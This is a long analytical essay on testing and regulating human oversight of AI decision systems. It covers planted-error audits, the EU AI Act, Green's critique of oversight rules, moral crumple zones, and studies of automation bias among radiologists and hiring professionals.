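The standard version of the theory treats the evidence in right and wrong cases as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and measures sensitivity by the distance between their peaks. On that model, the overseer in the example could do less damage by demanding much stronger evidence before overriding a decision. At the threshold that minimises errors, she would catch only about 12 per cent of wrong decisions and overturn about 0.4 per cent of right ones, reducing errors from 500 to roughly 470. An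 overseer with twice her sensitivity, at her own best threshold, would reduce them to about 200. If the overseer in the example performs badly, a warning to override less often will make her nearly harmless, but she needs better information or more skill to become useful.

Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. The EDPS notes that wrongly blocking a bank customer's payment is a nuisance, while missing a cancer can be fatal, and that organisations may instruct overseers accordingly. If each of the system's original errors did five times as much harm as each error the overseer introduced, her work would cut total harm from 2,500 units to 1,950 while more than doubling the number of errors. Someone has to decide how much weight each kind of error gets, preferably before seeing the results.

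### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of compliance tests. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist. Their sample items, which follow Article 14 closely, include whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training in the system's capacities and limitations, and whether someone has made her aware of her tendency to trust its outputs too much.

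Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors already know how to use them. They also catch some serious failures without an experiment, such as a hiring tool that has no override. But an auditor could keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift or the wording of warnings, each in any amount of detail. Items about the overseer's state of mind are also as hard to verify as Article 14's duty on automation bias.

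At the other end of the range, researchers observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of overseers different kinds of explanation and seeing which group catches more bad outputs. These studies test oversight directly, whereas a checklist mostly shows whether its components are in place. But they are slow and expensive, and they require expertise in running studies with human participants.

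Langer and colleagues do not claim that either method is enough. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company that explains its choices afterwards can present whatever it did as the best option available. The lack of standards may also discourage small businesses without a compliance department from using AI, because they cannot tell whether they are within the law.

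### A test with planted errors

The most direct test is to put known mistakes in front of overseers and count how many they catch. Langer and colleagues describe this kind of study only in outline, but it is easy to imagine one at the bank, where officers review the refusals the system recommends.

The assessor first needs a set of applications for which the correct decision is known. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the bank's own lending policy has to determine which decisions are correct. The assessor could take 1,200 old applications that two experienced lenders have already examined, and arrange for 60 of them to carry a refusal that the policy does not support, for example because the system ignored a second salary or added someone else's debt. The other 1,140 refusals would be correct. The planted mistakes should resemble those the system really makes,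 or officers may learn to recognise planted files and still miss real mistakes.

Officers should work under their normal conditions, with ten minutes a file and the usual interruptions and targets. At 48 files a day, the test would take 25 working days for one officer, or about two days for all 13. Workload changes how people do the job, so a test that gave officers more time would not show how they normally work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave participants in a design workshop 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, while others concentrated on borderline cases.

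A bank could also plant errors in live work. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as adding realistic but fictitious threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. Spain's AI supervisory agency would confine deliberate errors to test environments, but using an invented applicant avoids most of the danger to real people, provided the bank removes her from the queue before any decision reaches a credit agency. The bank can tell officers that some files are invented without saying which, so they cannot take extra care only when they are being tested.

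The assessor should record both rates and the time spent on each file. To find out whether the system's recommendation is misleading officers, the assessor can have some of them judge the same files without it. If 80 per cent of officers would lend to an applicant when they see only her file, and 50 per cent when the system recommends refusal, the recommendation probably caused the difference. The EDPS suggests a variant in which the overseer commits to an answer before seeing the system's. The draft European standard also has a testing clause for misleading recommendations.

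The pass mark has to cover both missed errors and wrong reversals, because an officer who reversed every refusal would catch all 60 planted errors. A reasonable rule might be that officers must catch at least 80 per cent of the errors and leave fewer than they found. Suppose they catch 51, or 85 per cent, and wrongly reverse 34 correct refusals. They pass, because the 9 errors they missed and the 34 they introduced total 43, fewer than the original 60. The assessor should set the rule before the test, or the bank will be tempted to argue for whatever its officers achieved.

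Oversight that passes a test can later stop working, so passing once is not enough. Langer and colleagues ask whether organisations should repeat such tests after system updates and changes of staff, and the later version of their paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* (2026), lists the timing of tests among the main difficulties. An update can introduce mistakes that overseers have never seen. It can also improve the system so much that their review adds more errors than it removes. For example, an overseer who catches 60 per cent of wrong decisions and flips 3 per cent of right ones would reduce 500 errors in 10,000 decisions to 485. If an update halved the system's errors to 250 and she carried on exactly as before, her review would raise the total to about 390, even though she had been certified on the basis of the earlier test.

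### What sixty planted errors can establish

If officers catch 51 of 60 planted errors, the test does not establish that they meet a pass mark of 80 per cent. Their measured detection rate is 85 per cent, but they would score somewhat differently on different files. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 74 to 92 per cent, so their true rate could easily be 76 per cent.

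The assessor would need roughly 250 planted errors to raise the bottom of that interval to 80 per cent with the same score. If 5 per cent of the files contain an error, that means 5,000 files, or eight full working days for all 13 officers. Planting an error in every second file would reduce the number of files to 500. But overseers become less vigilant when errors are rare, as the EDPS notes, and officers who expect an error in every second file will probably read more carefully than they do in their normal work. Their score would then overstate how well they normally catch errors.

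Pooling the officers' results can also hide a weak officer. An average of 85 per cent might combine several excellent officers with one who catches almost nothing, and the average does not help an applicant whose file goes to that officer. The test cannot reliably identify him, because with 60 planted errors among 13 people, each sees only four or five. Even for an officer who catches five out of five, the interval extends down to about 57 per cent. Large differences between officers would also make the interval for the whole group wider than the simple calculation suggests.

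Small tests are much better at exposing bad oversight. If the officers had caught only 30 of the 60, the interval would run from about 38 to 62 per cent, which is strong evidence that they fell short of a standard of 80. A certifier with a limited budget could therefore use a test of this size to reject applicants, but should be careful about what it claims about those who pass.

### Cost and transfer between workplaces

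A large bank can spare officers for a week to test whether oversight works, but a company with one recruiter cannot, and it is unlikely to employ anyone who knows how to design the study. Langer and colleagues do not want testing to place an undue burden on providers and deployers, but they also think reliable conclusions often require several studies, and eventually reviews that combine the results of many.

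Using someone else's results would save money, but those results may not apply, because even banks with the same software can differ in how much time and authority they give their officers. Fields differ even more, so success in one is weak evidence that oversight will work in another. Langer and colleagues observe that overseeing autonomous vehicles may require sustained attention, while people who oversee hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning.

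Findings about screen design should transfer between customers better than findings about staffing. If officers from ten banks catch more mistakes when the screen shows the original documents beside the score, an eleventh bank can expect some benefit from the same screen. Whether its officers have time to look at the documents depends on the bank. It would therefore make sense for the provider to run the expensive comparison of designs once, with overseers from several customers, and for each customer to run a smaller test of its own staffing. A provider that sells to 50 banks could spread the cost over all of them. The AI Act does not require this division of work, and the provider would have an incentive to choose customers with good officers for the comparison.

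### Errors without an agreed answer key

Testing oversight with planted errors requires a correct answer, but people disagree about what that answer is for some of the harms that oversight should prevent. Langer and colleagues give fairness as the main example, because it has several definitions that an organisation cannot satisfy all at once.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second meet the requirements. A hiring tool that invites exactly those 90 people treats all qualified applicants alike, but it invites the first group at twice the rate of the second. To equalize the rates with the same 90 places, the company must turn away 15 qualified people from the first group and invite 15 unqualified people from the second. If an assessor uses the tool's original results to test a recruiter's oversight, and the recruiter objects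 to the gap, her score depends on how the assessor defines fairness. Her objection counts as a caught error if fairness means equal invitation rates, but as a false alarm if it means treating qualified applicants alike.

An assessor can still test against a stated definition. For example, he could submit the same recorded answers under two different names and see whether the recruiter notices that the scores differ. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) proposes a monitor that could help her by flagging possibly unfair outputs for the overseer to check. But Langer and colleagues question whether a fairness monitor has succeeded if it detects only one kind of violation. The same doubt applies to a recruiter who passes a test for only one kind, and a certificate should at least state which kind the test covered.

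Bias that shows only in the totals needs a different test, aimed at the technician or analyst who watches them. The assessor could take five points off every applicant with a foreign accent in a month's results and see whether the analyst notices. Each attempt uses a whole batch of data, however, so the assessor can make only a few. If an analyst spots the problem in five batches out of six, the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, which is too wide to be much use.

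### Combining the two methods

Langer and colleagues regard finding a workable combination of checklists and empirical tests as one of the main tasks ahead. One option they suggest is to start with a checklist and add an empirical test if the results are not clear enough. They also want standards to keep up with research on preventing automation bias and preparing people to detect errors, and they want studies of what oversight requirements achieve once in force.

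The suggested order is sensible, but the decision to test should depend on the stakes, not on whether the checklist result is unclear. These researchers worry most about the company that meets every item on the checklist but whose overseers still catch nothing, and in that case the checklist result is clear. A certifier could use the checklist to reject a hiring tool with no working override, since there would be no point in testing its overseers. If a tool passes the checklist and could deprive people of a job or a home, the certifier would then require a test with planted errors, however good the paperwork looked. For an email classifier whose mistakes a colleague can correct in a minute, the checklist could be enough.

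## The view that oversight rules put responsibility in the wrong place

Some critics argue that rules requiring a human overseer make it too easy to adopt a bad system, and then leave the overseer to take the blame for it. They think the decision to use a system needs checking most. Anyone who tests whether a bank's loan officers miss errors made by lending software, for example, already assumes that the bank should be using the software.

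### Green's survey of oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes this argument about governments' use of algorithms to help decide who receives benefits, whom the police investigate and which defendants wait for trial in jail. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on 41 documents about how people should oversee such systems. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern controversial American risk assessments, such as a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen reports of child neglect. Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment the system produces a particular output.

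| What the policy requires | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits or safeguards on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A nominal human is enough to escape the rule |
| A person who keeps discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions, under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People often override the wrong outputs |
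| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines the word, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

Most of the systems that cause public anger already have a person at the end of the process, so limits on "solely" automated decisions do not apply to them. Some of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards, but by then the harm has happened, and many of those affected will not know they can ask.

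The documents that call for meaningful involvement suggest that the overseer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which people with authority, explanations or training still deferred to bad outputs or overrode good ones.

He also argues that this is to be expected, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff do and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether an algorithm's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own, especially when the algorithm gives no intelligible reasons. Green takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

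The rules also have two incompatible aims. Governments value algorithms for treating like cases alike and human judgement for making exceptions. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult the score when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

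### How a rule can protect a bad system

Green thinks oversight rules do harm if overseers cannot do what the rules require, because the rules make a doubtful system look safe. They also let its owners praise the system and then play down its role when criticized. Austria's public employment service praised the precision and objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When critics objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

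In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, with the chief citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible. The chief and the vendors had introduced a system known to perform poorly on Black faces in a city with a very large Black population, and the chief said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

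With an error rate like that, even a good overseer cannot do much. Out of 100 matches, four would be right and 96 wrong. A careful investigator might accept all the right ones and reject nine in ten of the wrong ones, but about ten of the 14 people she then pursued, or roughly 70 per cent, would be innocent.

Green applies the same reasoning to vendors who point to human overrides as a safeguard. An agency that trusts an algorithm only if staff often overrule it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

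### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves amid a series of alarms. One pulled the nose up, and the plane began to stall. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but while one pilot pushed his stick forward, the other pulled his back, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

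The angle eventually became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators found a combination of causes, including the system's feedback, the pilots' training and the crew's response. American news reports focused on the pilots. One typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had started to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

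Elish connects this to certification. Under the American rules she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But research has found that people are bad at rescuing a situation they were only monitoring a moment earlier. No certificate covered how the pilots and the automation would work together. When the combination failed, the autopilot had still met its standard, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

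A loan officer could end up in the same position. If the software has a working override and the bank has trained her to use it, the product and the bank's procedures will both look sound after a wrongful refusal, and the blame could fall on her for not overriding it.

The crash is only a partial example, because recovering from a stall is a basic skill, and Elish accepts that the pilots had the time and knowledge to do it. She argues that the design, the training and the delay in replacing the sensors made the error much more likely. Johann Laux, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave a clearer example in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. People blamed the pilots for two crashes of Boeing aircraft until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

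Elish thinks that operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer, and Elish suggests two reasons. The technician could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Slow investigation may therefore protect operators better than any rule about their duties. Her cases are a few famous accidents, though, and cannot show how often operators get too much blame.

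### Who is legally responsible for automation bias

The AI Act places its duties on the software firm, as provider, and the bank, as deployer. It does not make the loan officer legally responsible for her own automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes of that bias.

Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The likely causes of that bias include the design of the screen, but also tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty, the social environment and whether overseers must answer for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank controls most of the rest. In the published version of their article, Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of responsibility "asymmetric".

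Article 26, which covers the bank's choice of overseers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, which does, so the bank should also have to raise awareness of the bias as far as it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible but not certain.

Laux and Ruschemeier also think a software provider must do more than put a warning in the manual. Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, so in their view the provider must find out whether its measures work, and officers who show the bias could be evidence of a breach. The provider could then face a substantial fine.

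Someone would still have to prove that the bias had occurred, and a single bad decision would rarely be enough. Re-creating the officers' working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could study the training material and check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. If an officer had confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes, the expert would have some evidence of bias. The log of those decisions might also show that the bank had given her 600 files that day, so it matters who has to keep the log and who can see it.

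The provider cannot settle what counts as an error either. Suppose it tells an employer that its hiring tool is fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. If the tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio is 75 per cent, which alerts the overseer to a possible error. But her duty is to protect fundamental rights, so she also has to consider EU non-discrimination law, under which discrimination depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. She could therefore apply the provider's definition correctly and still reach the wrong legal conclusion.

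Because the Act mentions only over-reliance, it may also encourage providers to design systems that push overseers towards rejecting good outputs. The bank would bear the consequences of those errors, as would any applicants whose rights they violated.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify a loophole much like the one Green describes. A system on the Act's list can escape the high-risk class if, among other conditions, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider judges this before launch, and the Act does not define a proper review. A reviewer with automation bias might follow the system anyway, but the exempt system would fall outside Article 14, the only article that mentions this bias. The promise of human review would then reduce the scrutiny the system receives.

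As a modest remedy, they propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require it for every high-risk system.

### Institutional oversight

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, at least for high-stakes decisions. He calls this institutional oversight. Under his proposal, a state agency that wanted software to predict which unemployment claims are fraudulent would have to justify the software before using it.

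The agency first has to ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police, because he thinks they would violate people's rights even if they worked perfectly. Fraud detection is probably not one of them.

It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. Trust here does not mean that staff like the software. The agency must show that it predicts accurately and fairly for this particular task, and must disclose the source code, the training data and how the developers built it. The data must also measure the right thing. If investigators wrongly accused many people in the past, software that learns from their findings will learn to accuse similar people. The higher the stakes, the stronger the evidence has to be. Green combines the two questions in a grid:

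| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Checking whether a claimant earned more than a fixed limit needs little discretion, but deciding whether she meant to deceive the agency needs a great deal, so a person should make that decision even if the software is good.

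An agency that wants people and software to work together has to test the combination before launch. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the most promising designs with the agency's own staff. Suppose caseworkers alone misjudge 120 of 1,000 old claims, the software alone misjudges 100, and caseworkers using the software misjudge 110. The software would reduce the caseworkers' errors, but the caseworkers would not make the software safer, because their involvement would add ten errors. This design would fail because Green requires evidence both that the algorithm improves human decisions and that people can oversee it as expected.

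The agency also has to plan how to monitor the arrangement afterwards, for example by checking whether staff override the software more often for one racial group than for another. It should also watch for caseworkers who no longer feel responsible for their decisions.

Finally, the agency publishes all this in a report and cannot use the software until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's consent. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

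Under this arrangement, the leaders who chose the software have their reasons on record. Green would not fully excuse operators, but he would judge them by whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably have done what the agency asked of them.

### Designing oversight around distrust

After the agency gets approval, it must still decide who will oversee the software and who will check the overseers. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. He draws on a theory of democracy in which people can reasonably trust institutions because those institutions are built on distrust, for instance through term limits.

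Laux separates people who can change a decision before the system's output takes effect from those who can only correct it later, such as auditors. People in both groups can fail because they lack the necessary understanding or because they have bad incentives. A caseworker may not understand a fraud score, or may have a target that rewards her for closing files quickly. An auditor may be unable to interpret the system's logs, or may hope that the agency will hire him again.

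His six principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. At the agency, they could require a caseworker to give reasons for confirming an accusation, overseers to serve fixed terms, and two people to agree before the agency stops anyone's payments. The manager who bought the software would not also decide whether it was working. A claimant could challenge the decision in court, and the agency would publish what its overseers found.

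These measures should work better against bad incentives than against incompetence. Replacing an overseer every year limits the influence of one who wants to please her manager, but her successor will miss the same errors if nobody can recognise a wrong score. Laux offers the principles as a general framework and does not promise that they remove the risk.

### What the argument defeats

Green objects to the rule that an agency may use a risky system *because* a human oversees it. He does not want algorithms to run unsupervised, and in three of the four cells of his grid people make most or all of the decisions. An agency can keep a system and its overseers if it has tested both, though Green would assume that oversight fails until somebody shows otherwise.

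Green's evidence is also mostly about correcting errors, which is only one reason to have a person oversee a system. A caseworker who rarely catches a wrong score may still be able to shut the system down when it starts accusing everyone, or explain a decision to a claimant who wants to contest it. The studies he cites do not show that people are bad at these things. He also reports one exception on error correction, an evaluation in Allegheny County that found staff overrode many of the child-neglect tool's errors.

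Green worries that effective oversight makes an unjust system harder to oppose, and this concern would remain even if overseers became very good. But a city council's vote in favour of the system could also make it harder to oppose. Green might reply that elected representatives have a right to approve a policy that a caseworker lacks, which is true if they understood the evidence. A council with one evening to consider a technical report may be no better able to judge the evidence than an officer with three minutes for a file. Green concedes that good public participation remains an open challenge, and he doesn't offer the kind of evidence for institutional oversight that he demands for human oversight.

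Institutional review also cannot catch an individual wrong decision as it happens. Suppose the agency's software passes every test and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of 50,000 claimants a year. Reviewers can predict about 500 wrongful accusations, but not which claimants will be accused. Someone has to check the individual case to notice that an employer reported a claimant's wages twice, ideally in time for her to pay her rent. The conscientious official who found that a background check had confused Catherine Taylor with somebody else caught an error that no advance review could have caught.

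This is a good reason to keep people who can examine individual cases, and Green's proposal leaves room for them, but it doesn't justify assuming that they will catch the errors. If the agency's caseworkers catch 50 of the 500 errors, the people affected by the other 450 still have a grievance against whoever decided that this was good enough.

### What a certificate would have to cover

Green writes about laws rather than certificates, but a certificate that assessed only human oversight would not satisfy him. Detroit's police could have obtained one by training their investigators and authorising them to reject matches, and it would have made a system with a 96 per cent error rate look more respectable.

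To meet his objection, the assessor would have to start with the decision to use the system. The agency would need to show why it wanted an algorithm, what else it had considered, and who approved the choice. The certificate would also have to cover tests of the software on this task, tests of staff working with it, and monitoring results since launch. A software firm could not get this certificate for its product in general, because the answers depend on the agency and its staff. The IEEE's requirement that management sign off the intended use comes closest, but a signature only shows that somebody made the decision, whether or not the evidence supported it.

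The assessor should also ask what happens to overseers after a failure. If the agency's rules let it discipline a caseworker for missing an error that most of her colleagues missed in testing, she is a crumple zone. A certifier could require the agency to compare her conduct with the test results before blaming her, and to investigate the choice of software at the same time.

Even this certificate could not replace the approval at the end of Green's process. A certifier can confirm that the council saw the full report and voted before the launch, but has no authority to decide for the public whether the police should scan faces. The bank is a harder case because its borrowers have no council to vote on its software. A certifier could make the bank publish its reasons and test results and consult borrowers before launch, but the executives who profit from the system would still make the final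 decision.

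## Whether human overseers catch and correct errors

Researchers usually test oversight by giving people advice from a system that is sometimes wrong and recording how often they follow it. The results vary widely. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. In another, radiologists rejected between 20 and 75 per cent of a language model's wrong diagnoses, depending on how the model presented them. These results support Green's refusal to assume that oversight works, although in some cases people clearly improved on the system.

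### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the study that people cite most readily on this point, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to report how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

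| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Right answers out of 40 at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 25 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 26 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 or 29 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Anyone who accepted all 40 suggestions without looking at the images would have got 28 right, which is better than the two less experienced groups did and about as good as the third. The readers failed to correct most of the wrong suggestions and changed nearly one in five of the right ones. Experience helped, especially when the system rated an image as more suspicious than it was, but even the most experienced readers still made many errors.

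The experiment compares readings made with right and wrong AI suggestions, but not readings made with and without AI. Right suggestions help and some images are hard to read, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also points out that the researchers simulated the system, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice. A clinic would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong 12 times in 40.

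In a smaller study from July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten readers examine 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a real commercial tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 per cent (about ten cancers) to 39 per cent (five or six), according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter looks at these images when readers used the tool, although the differences (0.54 seconds a look instead of 0.56, for example) seem too small to explain the whole drop.

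False alarms had the opposite effect. When the tool marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, readers correctly dismissed the case 39 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent when they read alone. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did after seeing the tool's suspicion scores of 10 and 35 per cent. The low scores may have reassured them. These results differ from the 2023 experiment, in which inexperienced readers tended to follow suggestions that were too alarming.

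The contrast may arise because the reader can check the spot marked by a false alarm but has no such prompt when the system misses a cancer. Similarly, a bank supervisor who reviews only the loans that a system flags has no prompt to check the others.

The study had only ten readers, all of them used the tool on their second reading, and 40 of the 60 cases had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. A full account would also weigh the losses against any extra cancers that readers found among the 26 that the tool had marked. But the harm from wrong advice does not seem limited to mammograms. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved without advice.

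### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Unlike the radiologists, who wanted to find the errors, an overseer who shares a system's bias may not regard its output as an error. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) studied this in 2023 with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

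The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the hiring version, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending version, they received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to send back to the lender. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with details such as age, gender, nationality, education and income, and chose one from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

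About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those who saw grades which model had produced them, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who used the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who chose without a model tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model, it became a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce the nationality bias.

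Yet the professionals did not always defer to either model. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, and not to automation bias. The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. They overrode both models often but did not override the discriminatory one more, so an assessor who counted overrides at their workplaces might wrongly conclude that oversight was working well.

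Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override a system and whether their past decisions had been right.

The stakes in the experiment were only a few euros, and adding up numbers is not much like a real job. A real loan officer also has a fuller file and legal duties towards the applicant. But the experiment explicitly warned these professionals that the system might discriminate, which few banks would do so plainly, and the warning still did not protect the applicants. This matters for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers being aware of a system's limits and of their own tendency to trust it.

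### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Both can be true because a person can improve simply by copying a more accurate machine. Such a gain does not establish that the person catches the machine's mistakes. As Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, it also leaves open why the person is needed, apart from ethical and legal reasons.

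The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

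This supports Green's objection to asking staff to check a system that predicts better than they do. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is fairly close to the loan officer's position.

The average also hides large differences between experiments, most of which the analysis could not explain. Measures such as accuracy count a harmless mistake the same as one that causes someone to lose their home.

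Berger, Burton and colleagues (September 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and challenged the pessimistic reading of them. The typical study gave people one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so they had almost no opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. Only ten of the papers included any feedback on outcomes. In the conditions with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations). In the conditions without it, they did slightly worse (by 0.17). Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

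None of the studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others to receive none, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. But the criticism of the older evidence is fair, because a loan officer does the job for years and a 20-minute experiment may be a poor guide to how she performs in her second year. What she has learned by then depends on whether the bank tells her how her decisions turned out.

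### Advice from language models

Physicians have been the main subjects of experiments with language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, compared physicians who had access to a model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a later review, reports that 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with the model scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The larger loss in this trial seems to have come from good advice that physicians did not ask for, notice or accept.

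In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond when AI advice is wrong. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. A control group worked alone, and three other groups saw GPT-4's advice in different formats.

| Format of the advice | Cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
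|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 of 20 | 25 to 31% | 5.0 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| A ranked list of five possible diagnoses | 7 of 20 (first on the list) | 63 to 80% | 2.5 points higher (not statistically significant) |
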